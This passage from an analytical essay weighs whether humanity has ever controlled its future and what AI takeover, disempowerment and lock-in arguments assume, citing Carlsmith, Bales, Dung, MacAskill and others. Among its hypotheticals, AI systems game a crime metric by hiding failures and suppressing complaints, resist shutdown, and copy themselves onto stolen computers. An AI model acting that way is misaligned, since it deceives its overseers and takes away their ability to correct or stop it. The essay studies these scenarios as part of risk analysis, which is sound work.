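Pensioners, however, are treated well without being useful in this way. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet democratic governments spend large sums on them. Voting can evidently protect people whose work the economy no longer depends on. But workers also have their own reasons to support pensioners, since many have retired parents and most expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would be enough if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position.

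If AI made a country rich and its people unemployed, the government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only shift the burden from the economy to the state. People would have less economic influence over their government, and the government would have much more over them. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become full-time activists who compete for larger payments, which would give the government a reason to keep them away from power.

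Alaska has tried something like this on a small scale. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999, more than four in five voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend to about half the amount due under the usual formula, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still get a dividend, so their votes have had some effect, but they could not rely on its size.

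### Would the owners still be in charge?

If AI systems obey their owners, the owners should become more powerful. A few shareholders or officials might end up ruling everyone else, but those people would still be in control. This is a good objection to the strongest version of the argument, in which all humans lose power. Company bosses already understand only part of what happens inside their firms, yet the profits still go to shareholders.

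Mowshowitz says the paper needs a further, unstated assumption that AI systems will increasingly act without an owner's direct control, because anyone who insists on approving each decision will lose to rivals who don't. Suppose human owners who check their AI's decisions earn 10% a year, while funds that AI runs alone earn 20%. If the AI-run funds start with 1% of all wealth and everyone reinvests everything, they will have half of it after about 53 years. By then the human owners will be more than 150 times richer than when they began, so they may not feel they have lost anything.

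The example works only if nobody owns the AI-run funds, because people who own them and can still take the money out have the wealth. Lawmakers could also forbid funds without human owners, although Mowshowitz expects AI systems could get around such a ban by paying people to act as owners on paper. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that gives another precedent, in which English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth. But they lost it to other people, so this shows only that owning property doesn't guarantee power during rapid change.

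*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people end up with nothing even though they own everything. Machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. People own the firms and the electricity, and the firms decide how much power each machine gets. But each machine's software determines how much of the machine's output goes into copying itself. An efficient machine makes one copy, to replace itself, and then makes goods for people. A faulty one might make slightly more copies and pass the fault on to all of them.

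The market can keep faulty machines from spreading if buyers can see exactly how each machine works. Buyers will pay nothing for the faulty ones, so firms won't give those machines enough electricity to multiply. But if buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and spread.

Ely and Szentes are most interested in what happens when buyers can observe a machine's behaviour almost perfectly. Suppose they see the number of copies it made, h, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. An efficient machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1 + a looks normal. Even if firms scrap all the copies from a machine with a higher reading, the faulty type multiplies in each generation by

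h × G(1 + a − h)

where G is the probability that the error is no larger than the amount in brackets. The fault spreads if the result is more than 1. Suppose errors go up to 0.1 and large ones are rarer than small ones, tapering evenly to nothing at the limit. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives itself away 12.5% of the time. Since 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92, its type dies out. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies gives itself away only 0.5% of the time, and 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005, so its type spreads.

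Ely and Szentes prove that unless the readings are perfect, some small fault can always spread in this way. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing, and this can happen without any machine being hostile or wanting anything.

The result relies on large errors becoming very rare near the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, firms would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and scrapping its copies would be enough to stop it. The fault may also spread slowly. At 0.5% a generation, a fault that began in one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to reach half of them. In the model, people can't repair the software and no government can ban it. The result is better evidence that prices alone can't keep AI working for its owners than that its owners would starve.

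### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the future could branch or reverse in ways these accounts don't predict.

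Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, including a rule that studios can't force writers to use it. Jedlička is right that such conflicts could change the outcome. But the writers won because the studios still needed scripts from them. A group that waits until AI can replace it will have much less to bargain with.

Duvenaud's greatest hope is that AI systems loyal to their users will warn them and help them organise. But he thinks people may all see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate, as may have happened before the First World War. He also thinks a government might keep the best systems for itself and give everyone else versions that refuse to help with protests. He thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by something faster, such as a coup once much of the army is automated.

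### How far people still make the decisions

For now, most governments depend on people. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on company profits bring in about an eighth of tax revenue. Most of the rest comes from taxes on what people earn and spend. Armies still need soldiers, and most firms need staff.

The companies that build AI have gone furthest in handing work to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that when researchers gave the company's AI agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed 75% of the time at coding for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users.

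The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so this doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Many projects also require a long series of tasks. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing each task, its chance of completing a ten-task project without human help is about 1 in 2,400. At 95% per task, the chance is about 3 in 5. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent and that the agent gets one try at each. People could therefore remain essential to nearly every project while AI improves a great deal, and then stop being essential to most of them quite quickly.

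OpenAI's figures from September also show people supervising more work than they could do themselves. For every eight hours a researcher worked, agents ran for a total of about 25 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures running time, not achievement, and that humans still choose priorities, judge results and step in when a task goes wrong. According to Gear Live (2026), humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

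*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, that work could spread even with a person on every team. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people might keep formal authority after losing real influence, but adds that depending on AI doesn't have to lead to this.

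An official who has to approve 400 of an AI's decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Whether she still has any control over them depends on how often she can spot a bad one and whether her office would let her slow down to look.

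## Which arguments about AI catastrophe need humans to be in control now

An official who approves an AI's decisions can lose control of her own office whether or not humanity controls its future. Much of what people fear from AI may likewise be possible even if humanity isn't in control now. We can test this by listing the premises of each argument about AI catastrophe, removing any that imply humanity is in control now, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

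### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways AI systems that seized power could disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power over others, where power is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach decides how his players train but doesn't dominate them, because he has their consent and acts for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter or making friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilization.

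As Bales defines disenfranchisement, people can avoid it without having civilizational control. It is enough that humans play a central role in shaping events, whether through a worldwide vote, the whims of a single dictator, or any other process. Thousands of companies and governments pursuing different goals would count as such a process, even if nobody chose the result. So even if the no-control objection is true, people would still have a central role to lose.

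Bales also warns against assuming that if AI systems gain power, people must lose it. That assumption holds for domination, because nobody can dominate unless someone else is dominated. But a researcher who cures cancer gains power to do many things, and so do her patients. Writers usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. These resources give AI systems power to do things, so it takes a further argument to show that people would end up worse off. For instance, the AI systems might take resources that people need, or stop people from interfering.

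In his view, the most radical kinds of disempowerment are likely only under strong assumptions, such as that some AI systems will have goals that no amount of resources could satisfy. He considers the arguments for these assumptions speculative. None of the assumptions is about how much control humanity has now.

### Extinction

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument for extinction before criticising it:

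1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, those systems will probably pursue goals.
2. The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. Such systems could take control of the future from humans, either by quickly destroying humanity or by gradually gaining power and resources.

Premise 3 seems to imply that humans control the future now, but the conclusion would follow just as well if we replaced the premise with "such systems could kill everyone, or become powerful enough to get what they want". Grace complains that "control" is vague and that the argument seems to treat it as something one side can gain only if the other loses it, but guesses that people could fix these problems without endangering the argument.

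The no-control objection could still affect how much would be lost through extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a future people chose well would be worth 100 points and one that competition produced would be worth 10. If humanity had an even chance of being able to choose, extinction would destroy 55 points on average. If competition were certain to decide, extinction would destroy 10, though an unchosen future might turn out very well. In either case, extinction would also kill eight billion people, who have reasons for not wanting to die even if they expect little from the distant future.

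### Disempowered compared with whom?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, that understand what they could gain from power over people, and that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
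3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

He put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% the following year.

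Premises 1 to 4 are about AI systems and the people who build them. In premise 5, Carlsmith means that people would be powerless *relative to the AI systems*. He compares their position with that of chimpanzees today, who are powerless relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. The comparison works even if the no-control objection also applies to AI. Competition between AI systems might produce a world that none of them chose, and people would still be powerless relative to those systems.

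Carlsmith doesn't claim the comparison proves that cleverer beings will always take charge. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but they have never decided what happens to mice.

The objection has more force against premise 6. Carlsmith thinks it might eventually be right for people to share power with AI systems, but he wants them to choose this deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing. Humanity has never made such a large choice. If it can't, people who avoid having a future forced on them by AI systems may have a different one forced on them by competition. Premise 6 could still be true, because a future in which AI systems had all the power might be far worse for people than one that human competition produced. Carlsmith accepts that someone who expects AI systems to create a good future could reject the premise.

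### Arguments worded as a loss of control

Ngo's "second species" argument ends with AI systems "gaining control of humanity's future". It doesn't follow that humanity had that control before. When Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, they gained the power to decide whether the dodos there survived, a power the dodos had never had. Within about a century the dodos were extinct, largely because of the rats, pigs and other animals that came with the ships. Nobody had planned this, so the dodos died out without anyone taking control of their future. Chin and colleagues similarly point out that AI could cause people to lose control just by disrupting things, even if no AI gained control.

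AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* depends much more on how things are now. (An "x-risk", or existential risk, is a risk of existential catastrophe.) It starts from the idea that people may soon stop driving cars because machines drive better, and suggests that the same could happen wherever people now use their judgment:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
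2. People will therefore give most decisions to them.
3. AI systems will often be able to make other decisions too, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

If humanity has never controlled its future, premise 4 is wrong, because humans can't lose control they don't have. Premise 5 has a worse problem, because it would then imply that the present, which was once the future, should be bad by human standards. Plenty of it is, but for most of history nearly half of all children died before they were fifteen, and now about 4% do. Someone who thinks humanity has never controlled its future therefore has good reason to reject premise 5.

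We could repair the argument by replacing both premises with the premise that the future will be bad if AI systems make most decisions and those decisions take less account of people's needs than human decisions did. This version doesn't assume that humanity was ever in control, but it does need some evidence about what goals AI systems will have or what behavior competition will reward.

AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people don't usually lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. Software approves or refuses millions of card payments every day, and the banks that use it are still in charge of their money. Control depends more on who sets a machine's goals and whether they can change them than on how many decisions the machine makes.

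AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that is harder to answer. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but has no adult friends to help him choose. Many people apply, and he can't tell which of them would look after his interests. He has never run the company and can't, but a dishonest manager could still leave him with nothing.

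Christiano's warning also depends on people being able to steer society now. If they can't, he can warn only that they will lose the influence they do have, which is a weaker claim.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Leong (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, recommended his paper to readers of an online forum, where Dung discussed it with critics. The argument has five premises:

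1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Premise 5 is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed if it tried. His definition of disempowerment is a bigger problem. He says humanity is permanently disempowered if it is permanently unable to determine its own future. If competition will always determine history, humanity is already permanently disempowered, and the conclusion would be true even if AI were never developed any further.

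That can't be what Dung means. He also uses the example of chimpanzees, whose survival and living conditions depend on what humans want, and he thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment. If "disempowered" means that AI systems decide whether and how people live, none of his premises requires humanity to be in control now.

| Argument | Main harm | What people must have now | Does the no-control objection affect it? |
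|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by misaligned AI | Death | Their lives | Only the size of the loss |
| Carlsmith | Domination, disenfranchisement | Some power compared with AI systems | Premise 6, in part |
| Ngo | Disenfranchisement | More control than other species | No |
| AI Impacts | Disenfranchisement | Civilizational control | Yes, premises 4 and 5 |
| Christiano | Disenfranchisement | An ability to steer society | Yes |
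| Dung | Extinction, domination | Freedom from rule by AI systems | His definition, but not his argument |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Disenfranchisement, perhaps incapacitation | Influence, and work that others need | No |

### Control of an AI system and control of the future

Official documents often use "loss of control" in a narrower sense. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described it as society no longer being able to meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) referred to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described it as a situation in which regaining control would be either extremely costly or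 impossible.

According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

These definitions are about control of AI systems, and people clearly have some of that. An engineer who wants her company's chatbot to stop answering customers can switch it off. The company therefore has institutional control over its chatbot, and it could lose that control even if nobody has ever controlled the course of history. Lee's claim that "we never had control" can't be true of control over systems like this chatbot.

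The exact wording matters for models that anyone can download. A company that has released such a model can't change or shut down every copy, so under the European wording it has arguably already lost some control. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost only when a model is outside *anyone's* control, and whoever runs a copy can still stop it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares many definitions of loss of control and finds no agreement. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, includes cases where an AI system merely "deviates from rules" set by its designers or operators. Read literally, this could cover a chatbot that swears after someone has told it not to. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an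 event does and how hard it is to stop. In the mildest, people can contain the harm fairly easily, and in the most extreme, humanity dies out. They left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control more broadly, to include cases where people passively give up control. It adds that control could be lost gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This is closer to losing control of the future, so the no-control objection is more relevant. But people do control particular companies and ministries, and they can give up that control too.

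Chin and colleagues say that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of what people care about, without making clear how. Either can happen without the other. An AI program might copy itself onto thousands of stolen computers, where nobody can get rid of it, but use them only to earn cryptocurrency. Most people's lives would then go on as before. A hospital's AI system might obey every order, but if its supplier goes bankrupt after the staff have forgotten how to work without the system, the hospital may be unable to treat its patients.

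### Losing influence when there is little to begin with

Even if people have little influence over history, they could lose most of it to AI. This answers anyone who accepts the no-control objection and argues that people would hardly miss the little influence they have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 to 1 for people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. If people are at 0.2 now and AI reduced this to 0.02, they would lose 90% of their influence. They would have nothing to lose only if they were already at 0, and their eradication of smallpox shows that they were above 0.

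A small amount of control can also matter a lot. In 1995, a stroke left the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed. He could still blink his left eye, and he wrote a book by blinking to choose each letter as someone recited the alphabet. Losing the use of that eyelid too would have taken away very little movement but almost everything he could still do.

It is harder to say whether people should want to keep influence that gives nobody control over the future. As long as economies need human workers and customers, they tend to produce things that people value. If machines took over those roles, people could lose those things, even though nobody had controlled the outcome before. If human actions instead affected history at random, machines could replace them without necessarily making anyone worse off.

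Garfinkel suggested clearer replacements for "losing control of our future", and two of them are comparisons of this kind. One is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. The other is that people in the future might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. He also suggested that humanity might miss a chance to take control. He noted that these things could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended.

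The words "even the most powerful" matter because most people in the past had little say in how they lived. A medieval serf often couldn't marry or leave the village without his lord's permission. But the lord could do both, and a Chinese emperor could have a canal dug across half the country. A world in which presidents and billionaires had no more say than serfs would be new, and someone can fear it without believing that lords and emperors ever controlled the long-run future.

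Garfinkel's wording also leaves out the case of a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to rule everyone else. Nearly everyone would be disempowered, but the case wouldn't fit his description because the dictator would have more influence than anyone in history.

His comparison with *The Matrix* shows that people could lose their influence without becoming dissatisfied. Many of the people in the simulated world seem content, and one man who has escaped betrays his friends to go back. In Bales's sense, the machines dominate the people inside. It is less clear whether the machines have also incapacitated them, because the people still have jobs and friends, though only simulated ones.

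Bales also mentions that AI systems could influence civilization indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. If they did this well enough, people surveyed might say they had never been happier with the way things were going.

### Living well on 1% of the world's income

In the discussion under Leong's post, the researcher Matthew Barnett complained that Dung's idea of disempowerment covers two very different futures. In one, AI systems keep people poor and oppressed. In the other, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living and AI systems generally treat them well. Barnett thinks the second would be acceptable and is more or less what will happen by default. Dung replied that he had mainly meant extinction or permanent oppression.

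People could be rich on a small share of a huge economy. World income is now roughly $14,000 a person. If AI made the economy 1,000 times as large and the population stayed the same, 1% of it would be $140,000 a person. If the economy grew only tenfold, 1% would be $1,400. The economy would need to grow a hundredfold for a 1% share to match today's average income.

Even $140,000 might not buy everything that people can afford now. Machines with 99% of the world's income could outbid them for anything in limited supply, such as land. People might have excellent medicine and entertainment but nowhere of their own to live, unless they already owned a home or the law reserved some land for them.

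This would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Bales describes a similar case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy. He leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. Nobody now has any say over what happens around distant stars, so people would lose only influence they might otherwise have gained later.

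Barnett expects AI systems to compromise with people because both sides usually lose more by fighting than by trading. Bales also thinks that peaceful trade might suit AI systems better, since people could fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Suppose, for example, that the two sides are dividing resources worth 100, that each would lose 10 in a war whoever won, and that both believe the AI systems would have a 99% chance of winning everything. The AI systems can expect 99 − 10 = 89 from a war, and people can expect 1 − 10 = −9. Both sides would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave the AI systems more than 89.

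Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that the two sides might disagree about who would win. If people thought they had an even chance, they would expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and refuse to accept less. The machines would still want at least 89. Together they would demand 129 with only 100 to share, so they would fight.

Peace in the model doesn't mean that people do well. The machines in the first case would give up as much as 11 to avoid a war, but people would rather get nothing than fight. If better weapons reduced the machines' losses from a war from 10 to 1, the most they would give up would fall from 11 to 2. The machines could also demand a new settlement whenever their position improved.

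Carlsmith similarly worries about sharing power with misaligned AI systems. He imagines that people might have to do this if a system had made so many copies of itself that destroying them all would require, for example, shutting down the internet. He doubts that the arrangement would be stable, because AI systems with long-term goals would have reasons to keep gaining power. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might end, in an AI-run state that treats people as threats or inconveniences. Duvenaud suggested in his interview with Wiblin that governments that tried to preserve people's rights might be at a disadvantage compared with those that restricted them.

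Something like this happened to the Lakota of the northern Great Plains. In 1868, after they and their allies had forced the US Army to abandon several forts, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for them. Six years later an army expedition found gold there. By 1877 the army had defeated most of the Lakota, and Congress took the land. The treaty lasted only until the United States had both a strong reason to break it and the power to do so.

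But weakness doesn't always lead to ruin. Also in 1868, Liechtenstein disbanded its army of about eighty men. It has had no army since, yet it survived two world wars and is now one of the richest countries per person. Its neighbours had no gold rush to tempt them, and it has profited by doing business with them. People might be equally safe among powerful AI systems if they had nothing those systems badly wanted, or if the systems cared about keeping their promises.

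Their safety would depend on very small probabilities. If there were a 1% chance each year that the AI systems would stop honouring the arrangement, the arrangement would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 90%. People living on 1% of the world's income might have no way to reduce that risk, however comfortable they were. Today, badly treated people can sometimes strike, sue, vote or leave, whether or not humanity has ever controlled its future.

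## Losing the chance of control rather than control itself

People have potential control if they lack control now but have a real possibility of gaining it. A ten-year-old can't vote, for example, so a law barring her from voting for life would take away nothing she has now, but she would still have a serious complaint. Humanity may be in a similar position. Even if it has never controlled its future, it might gain control later, and AI could end that possibility.

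Someone with this fear can accept the no-control objection's account of history and reject only the idea that people without control have nothing to lose. Garfinkel offered a version of this fear as one of his replacements for "losing control of our future". He wrote that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating closely and then locking some things in (making them very hard to change), and that it may miss this opportunity if it handles AI badly. A commenter under his post put it more simply, writing that misaligned AI could make humanity lose its potential to control the future, which requires only that the potential exists.

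Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, also think that competition has largely determined the future so far. As an example, they say that Japan largely gave up firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and kept a social order led by samurai for over two hundred years, until the threat from the West forced it to take up guns again. (This overstates how far Japan gave up guns, since many farmers kept them to protect their crops.) They think AI could change this pattern, either by helping at least some people shape the future according to their values or by ending humanity's potential to do so.

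In one example, police forces hand decisions to AI systems trained to reduce *reported* crime. At first the reported rate falls, policing seems to be improving, and the police train fewer people to do the work. Later the systems also learn to reduce the figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. They resist being shut down, because that would make reported crime rise. If something similar happened in business and government, people could lose their chance to decide how to run the world before they had ever used it.

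People could also lose the chance of control without any AI system seizing power. Clarke and Whittlestone point to scenarios like Bostrom's, in which competition between minds that run on computers favours those that do nothing but work. Biological people need a minimum level of well-being to keep competing, but such minds might not. If nobody were left who wanted a better future, having the means to choose one would be useless.

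### What it means to lose potential

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explains that losing that potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Humanity might die out, civilization might collapse and never recover, or civilization might survive in a terrible form that nobody could escape.

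According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord describes potential as what humanity can achieve through "the combined actions of each and every human". Humanity doesn't need any way of making decisions now to have potential in this sense. Ord's description resembles Collins's view that an unorganised crowd can do whatever its members' actions could together bring about. The no-control objection is therefore no reason to think humanity lacks potential in Ord's sense.

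But humanity's potential, as Ord describes it, differs from potential control, because he counts any new moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". If AI systems that cared about right and wrong took over and built a wonderful civilization, they might fulfil the potential he describes, even though people would have lost their chance to control the future.

It is also unclear when potential has been lost. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as it was before the dictator took over, yet the takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves concludes that losing potential is best understood as losing expected value, which weights the value of each possible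 future by its probability. If she is right, we need to ask how likely humanity is to gain control, not only whether it could.

### How AI could make lasting control possible

China's First Emperor expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it fell within about four years of his death. Rulers have rarely been able to determine the future for long, partly because they die and their successors want different things.

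AI could remove some of these obstacles. Assadi points out that books get lost, and that writing something down always loses information. An AGI could store complicated values digitally and correct errors in the copies. It needn't age or die, and if its goals drifted, someone might be able to reset it to an earlier state. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the survivors replace whatever is lost. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 100 billion billion. But a war could destroy every site at once, so the true risk would be much higher.

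In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, to describe how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, and put it in charge of an army and police force made up of AI systems and robots. The power would keep copies of the AGI in several places, and could reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals after learning new things. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

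The ghosts would struggle with a case about the internet. Someone would have to explain two centuries of history to them, and what they learned might change their minds. Similarly, perfect copies of an AGI's goals wouldn't settle how to apply those goals to things nobody had thought of when the goals were written down. The original AGI could still reject an obvious betrayal, such as a later version that abolished elections.

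Control of this kind wouldn't need a single dominant power. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI systems would obey it. Verifying this would require much better ways of reading an AI system's goals from its inner workings than anyone has now. Clarke and Whittlestone add that AI systems might be better than people at making promises that others can trust, which could help states avoid arms races.

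A government might not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill imagines one that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure twenty more, then another forty, and so on. If each stage had a 10% chance of failing, the government would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

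The same methods would work whether the goals came from a dictator or from a vote of the whole world.

### How much chance would a takeover cost?

Suppose humanity has a 0.2 chance of gaining lasting control if AI systems don't take over, and there is a 0.1 chance that they will take over and permanently rule out human control. Humanity's overall chance of gaining lasting control is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is 0.02 lower than it would be without the risk of a takeover. In general, if *c* is the chance of gaining control without a takeover and *t* is the chance of a takeover, the risk of a takeover lowers humanity's overall chance by *t* × *c*.

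These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *c*. This table keeps *t* at 0.1 and varies *c*:

| Chance of control without a takeover (*c*) | Overall chance of control | Cost of the takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree greatly about how much chance of control humanity could lose. If one puts *c* at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.01, the first person's estimate of the loss is fifty times as large.

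Greaves says that an existential catastrophe might be a loss of more than 90% of expected value, though 50% would also be a reasonable threshold. Whether losing the chance of control would qualify depends on how large the chance was. Suppose again that a future that people chose well would be worth 100 points and one that competition produced would be worth 10. Suppose also that a future under AI systems would be worth 10, so that a takeover would remove only the chance of the better future. If *c* is 0.2, the expected value without a takeover is 28 points, and a takeover would reduce it to 10, a loss of 64%. If *c* is 0.01, the expected value would fall only from 10.9 to 10, a loss of about 8%. On these figures, losing the chance would meet the 50% standard if *c* were above about 0.11, and could never meet the 90% standard.

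So far, these sums have counted AI only as a danger, but *c* may be as high as 0.2 only because of AI. If humanity would have a 0.02 chance of gaining control without advanced AI, building it would raise the chance to 0.18, despite the risk of a takeover. Someone who cared only about potential control would then want people to build advanced AI eventually, but should still want developers to wait if waiting would make a takeover less likely. Most people also care about staying alive, which gives them a further reason for caution.

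### Is AI the first and last opportunity?

Another commenter under Garfinkel's post went further, claiming that people have never really controlled where history goes and that AI is now bound to take control of it, for better or worse. Shaping this transition would then be humanity's "first and last opportunity". The commenter accepted that AI is more likely to be one opportunity among several, but thought the less likely case was so much more important that people might be justified in basing most work on AI risk on the assumption that it is true.

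Whether that bet makes sense depends on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose that missing the opportunity would lower humanity's chance of control by 0.2 if it were the last one, but by only 0.02 if others would follow. If there is a 25% chance that it is the last, the last-opportunity case adds 0.05 to the expected loss and the other case adds 0.015. If there is only a 5% chance, the figures are 0.01 and 0.019. On these assumptions, the last-opportunity case accounts for most of the expected loss only if its probability is above 1 in 11.

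AI is probably not the first opportunity. The Baruch Plan would have put the most dangerous technology of 1946 under international authority, and governments might have built on that. AI would be the last opportunity only if somebody or something took control and kept it. If obedient AI systems merely helped states compete faster, those states might still reach an agreement later. Even MacAskill, who thinks some lock-in this century is fairly likely, expects the century to remove only about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, which would leave later generations a great deal to influence.

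### A chance nobody knows how to take

Critics could reply that a possibility is worth little if nobody knows how to realise it. No one has a workable plan for putting humanity in charge of its future, and developers can't yet build an AI system that anyone should trust to enforce such a plan for a thousand years. Assadi argues that if we think decision-makers have little ability to shape history, we should also doubt that they can stop competition from deciding the future.

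In 1700 nobody knew how to eradicate smallpox, but a disaster that ended medical research that year would still have greatly harmed later generations. People then also hoped to turn lead into gold, which alchemy never achieved. Our present ignorance of how to control the future doesn't tell us which of these two goals it resembles.

People who fear the loss of potential control therefore need a reason to think that *c* is well above zero. The best reason is that technology might remove several old obstacles to control, such as the deaths of rulers and promises that nobody can verify. That makes control more likely than it was in 1700, but it doesn't establish a specific probability such as 0.2.

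### Obedient AI and failed politics

Even if AI systems were obedient, humanity could still miss its chance to control its future. Garfinkel compares missing it to the failure of the Baruch Plan, which had much more to do with politics than with how engineers designed the technology.

The original figures support him. They imply a 0.1 chance that AI systems take over, a 0.18 chance that humanity gains control, and a 0.72 chance that neither happens. Preventing every takeover would raise humanity's chance of control only from 0.18 to 0.2. If better cooperation between states increased *c* from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance would rise to 0.27, even with the same risk of a takeover.

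Preventing takeovers is still worthwhile. If a takeover had a probability of 0.9, the same improvement in cooperation would raise humanity's chance only from 0.02 to 0.03. States also couldn't use AI systems to enforce a treaty if those systems didn't do what they were built to do.

### Control by which humans?

Clarke and Whittlestone admit that a future shaped by human values might be no better than one shaped by competition, because the outcome depends on whose values they are. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future if "some group of humans" had at one point decided what goals to give the AGIs. A dictator and a few engineers would meet this low standard, and everyone else would lose their potential control just as they would if AI systems took over.

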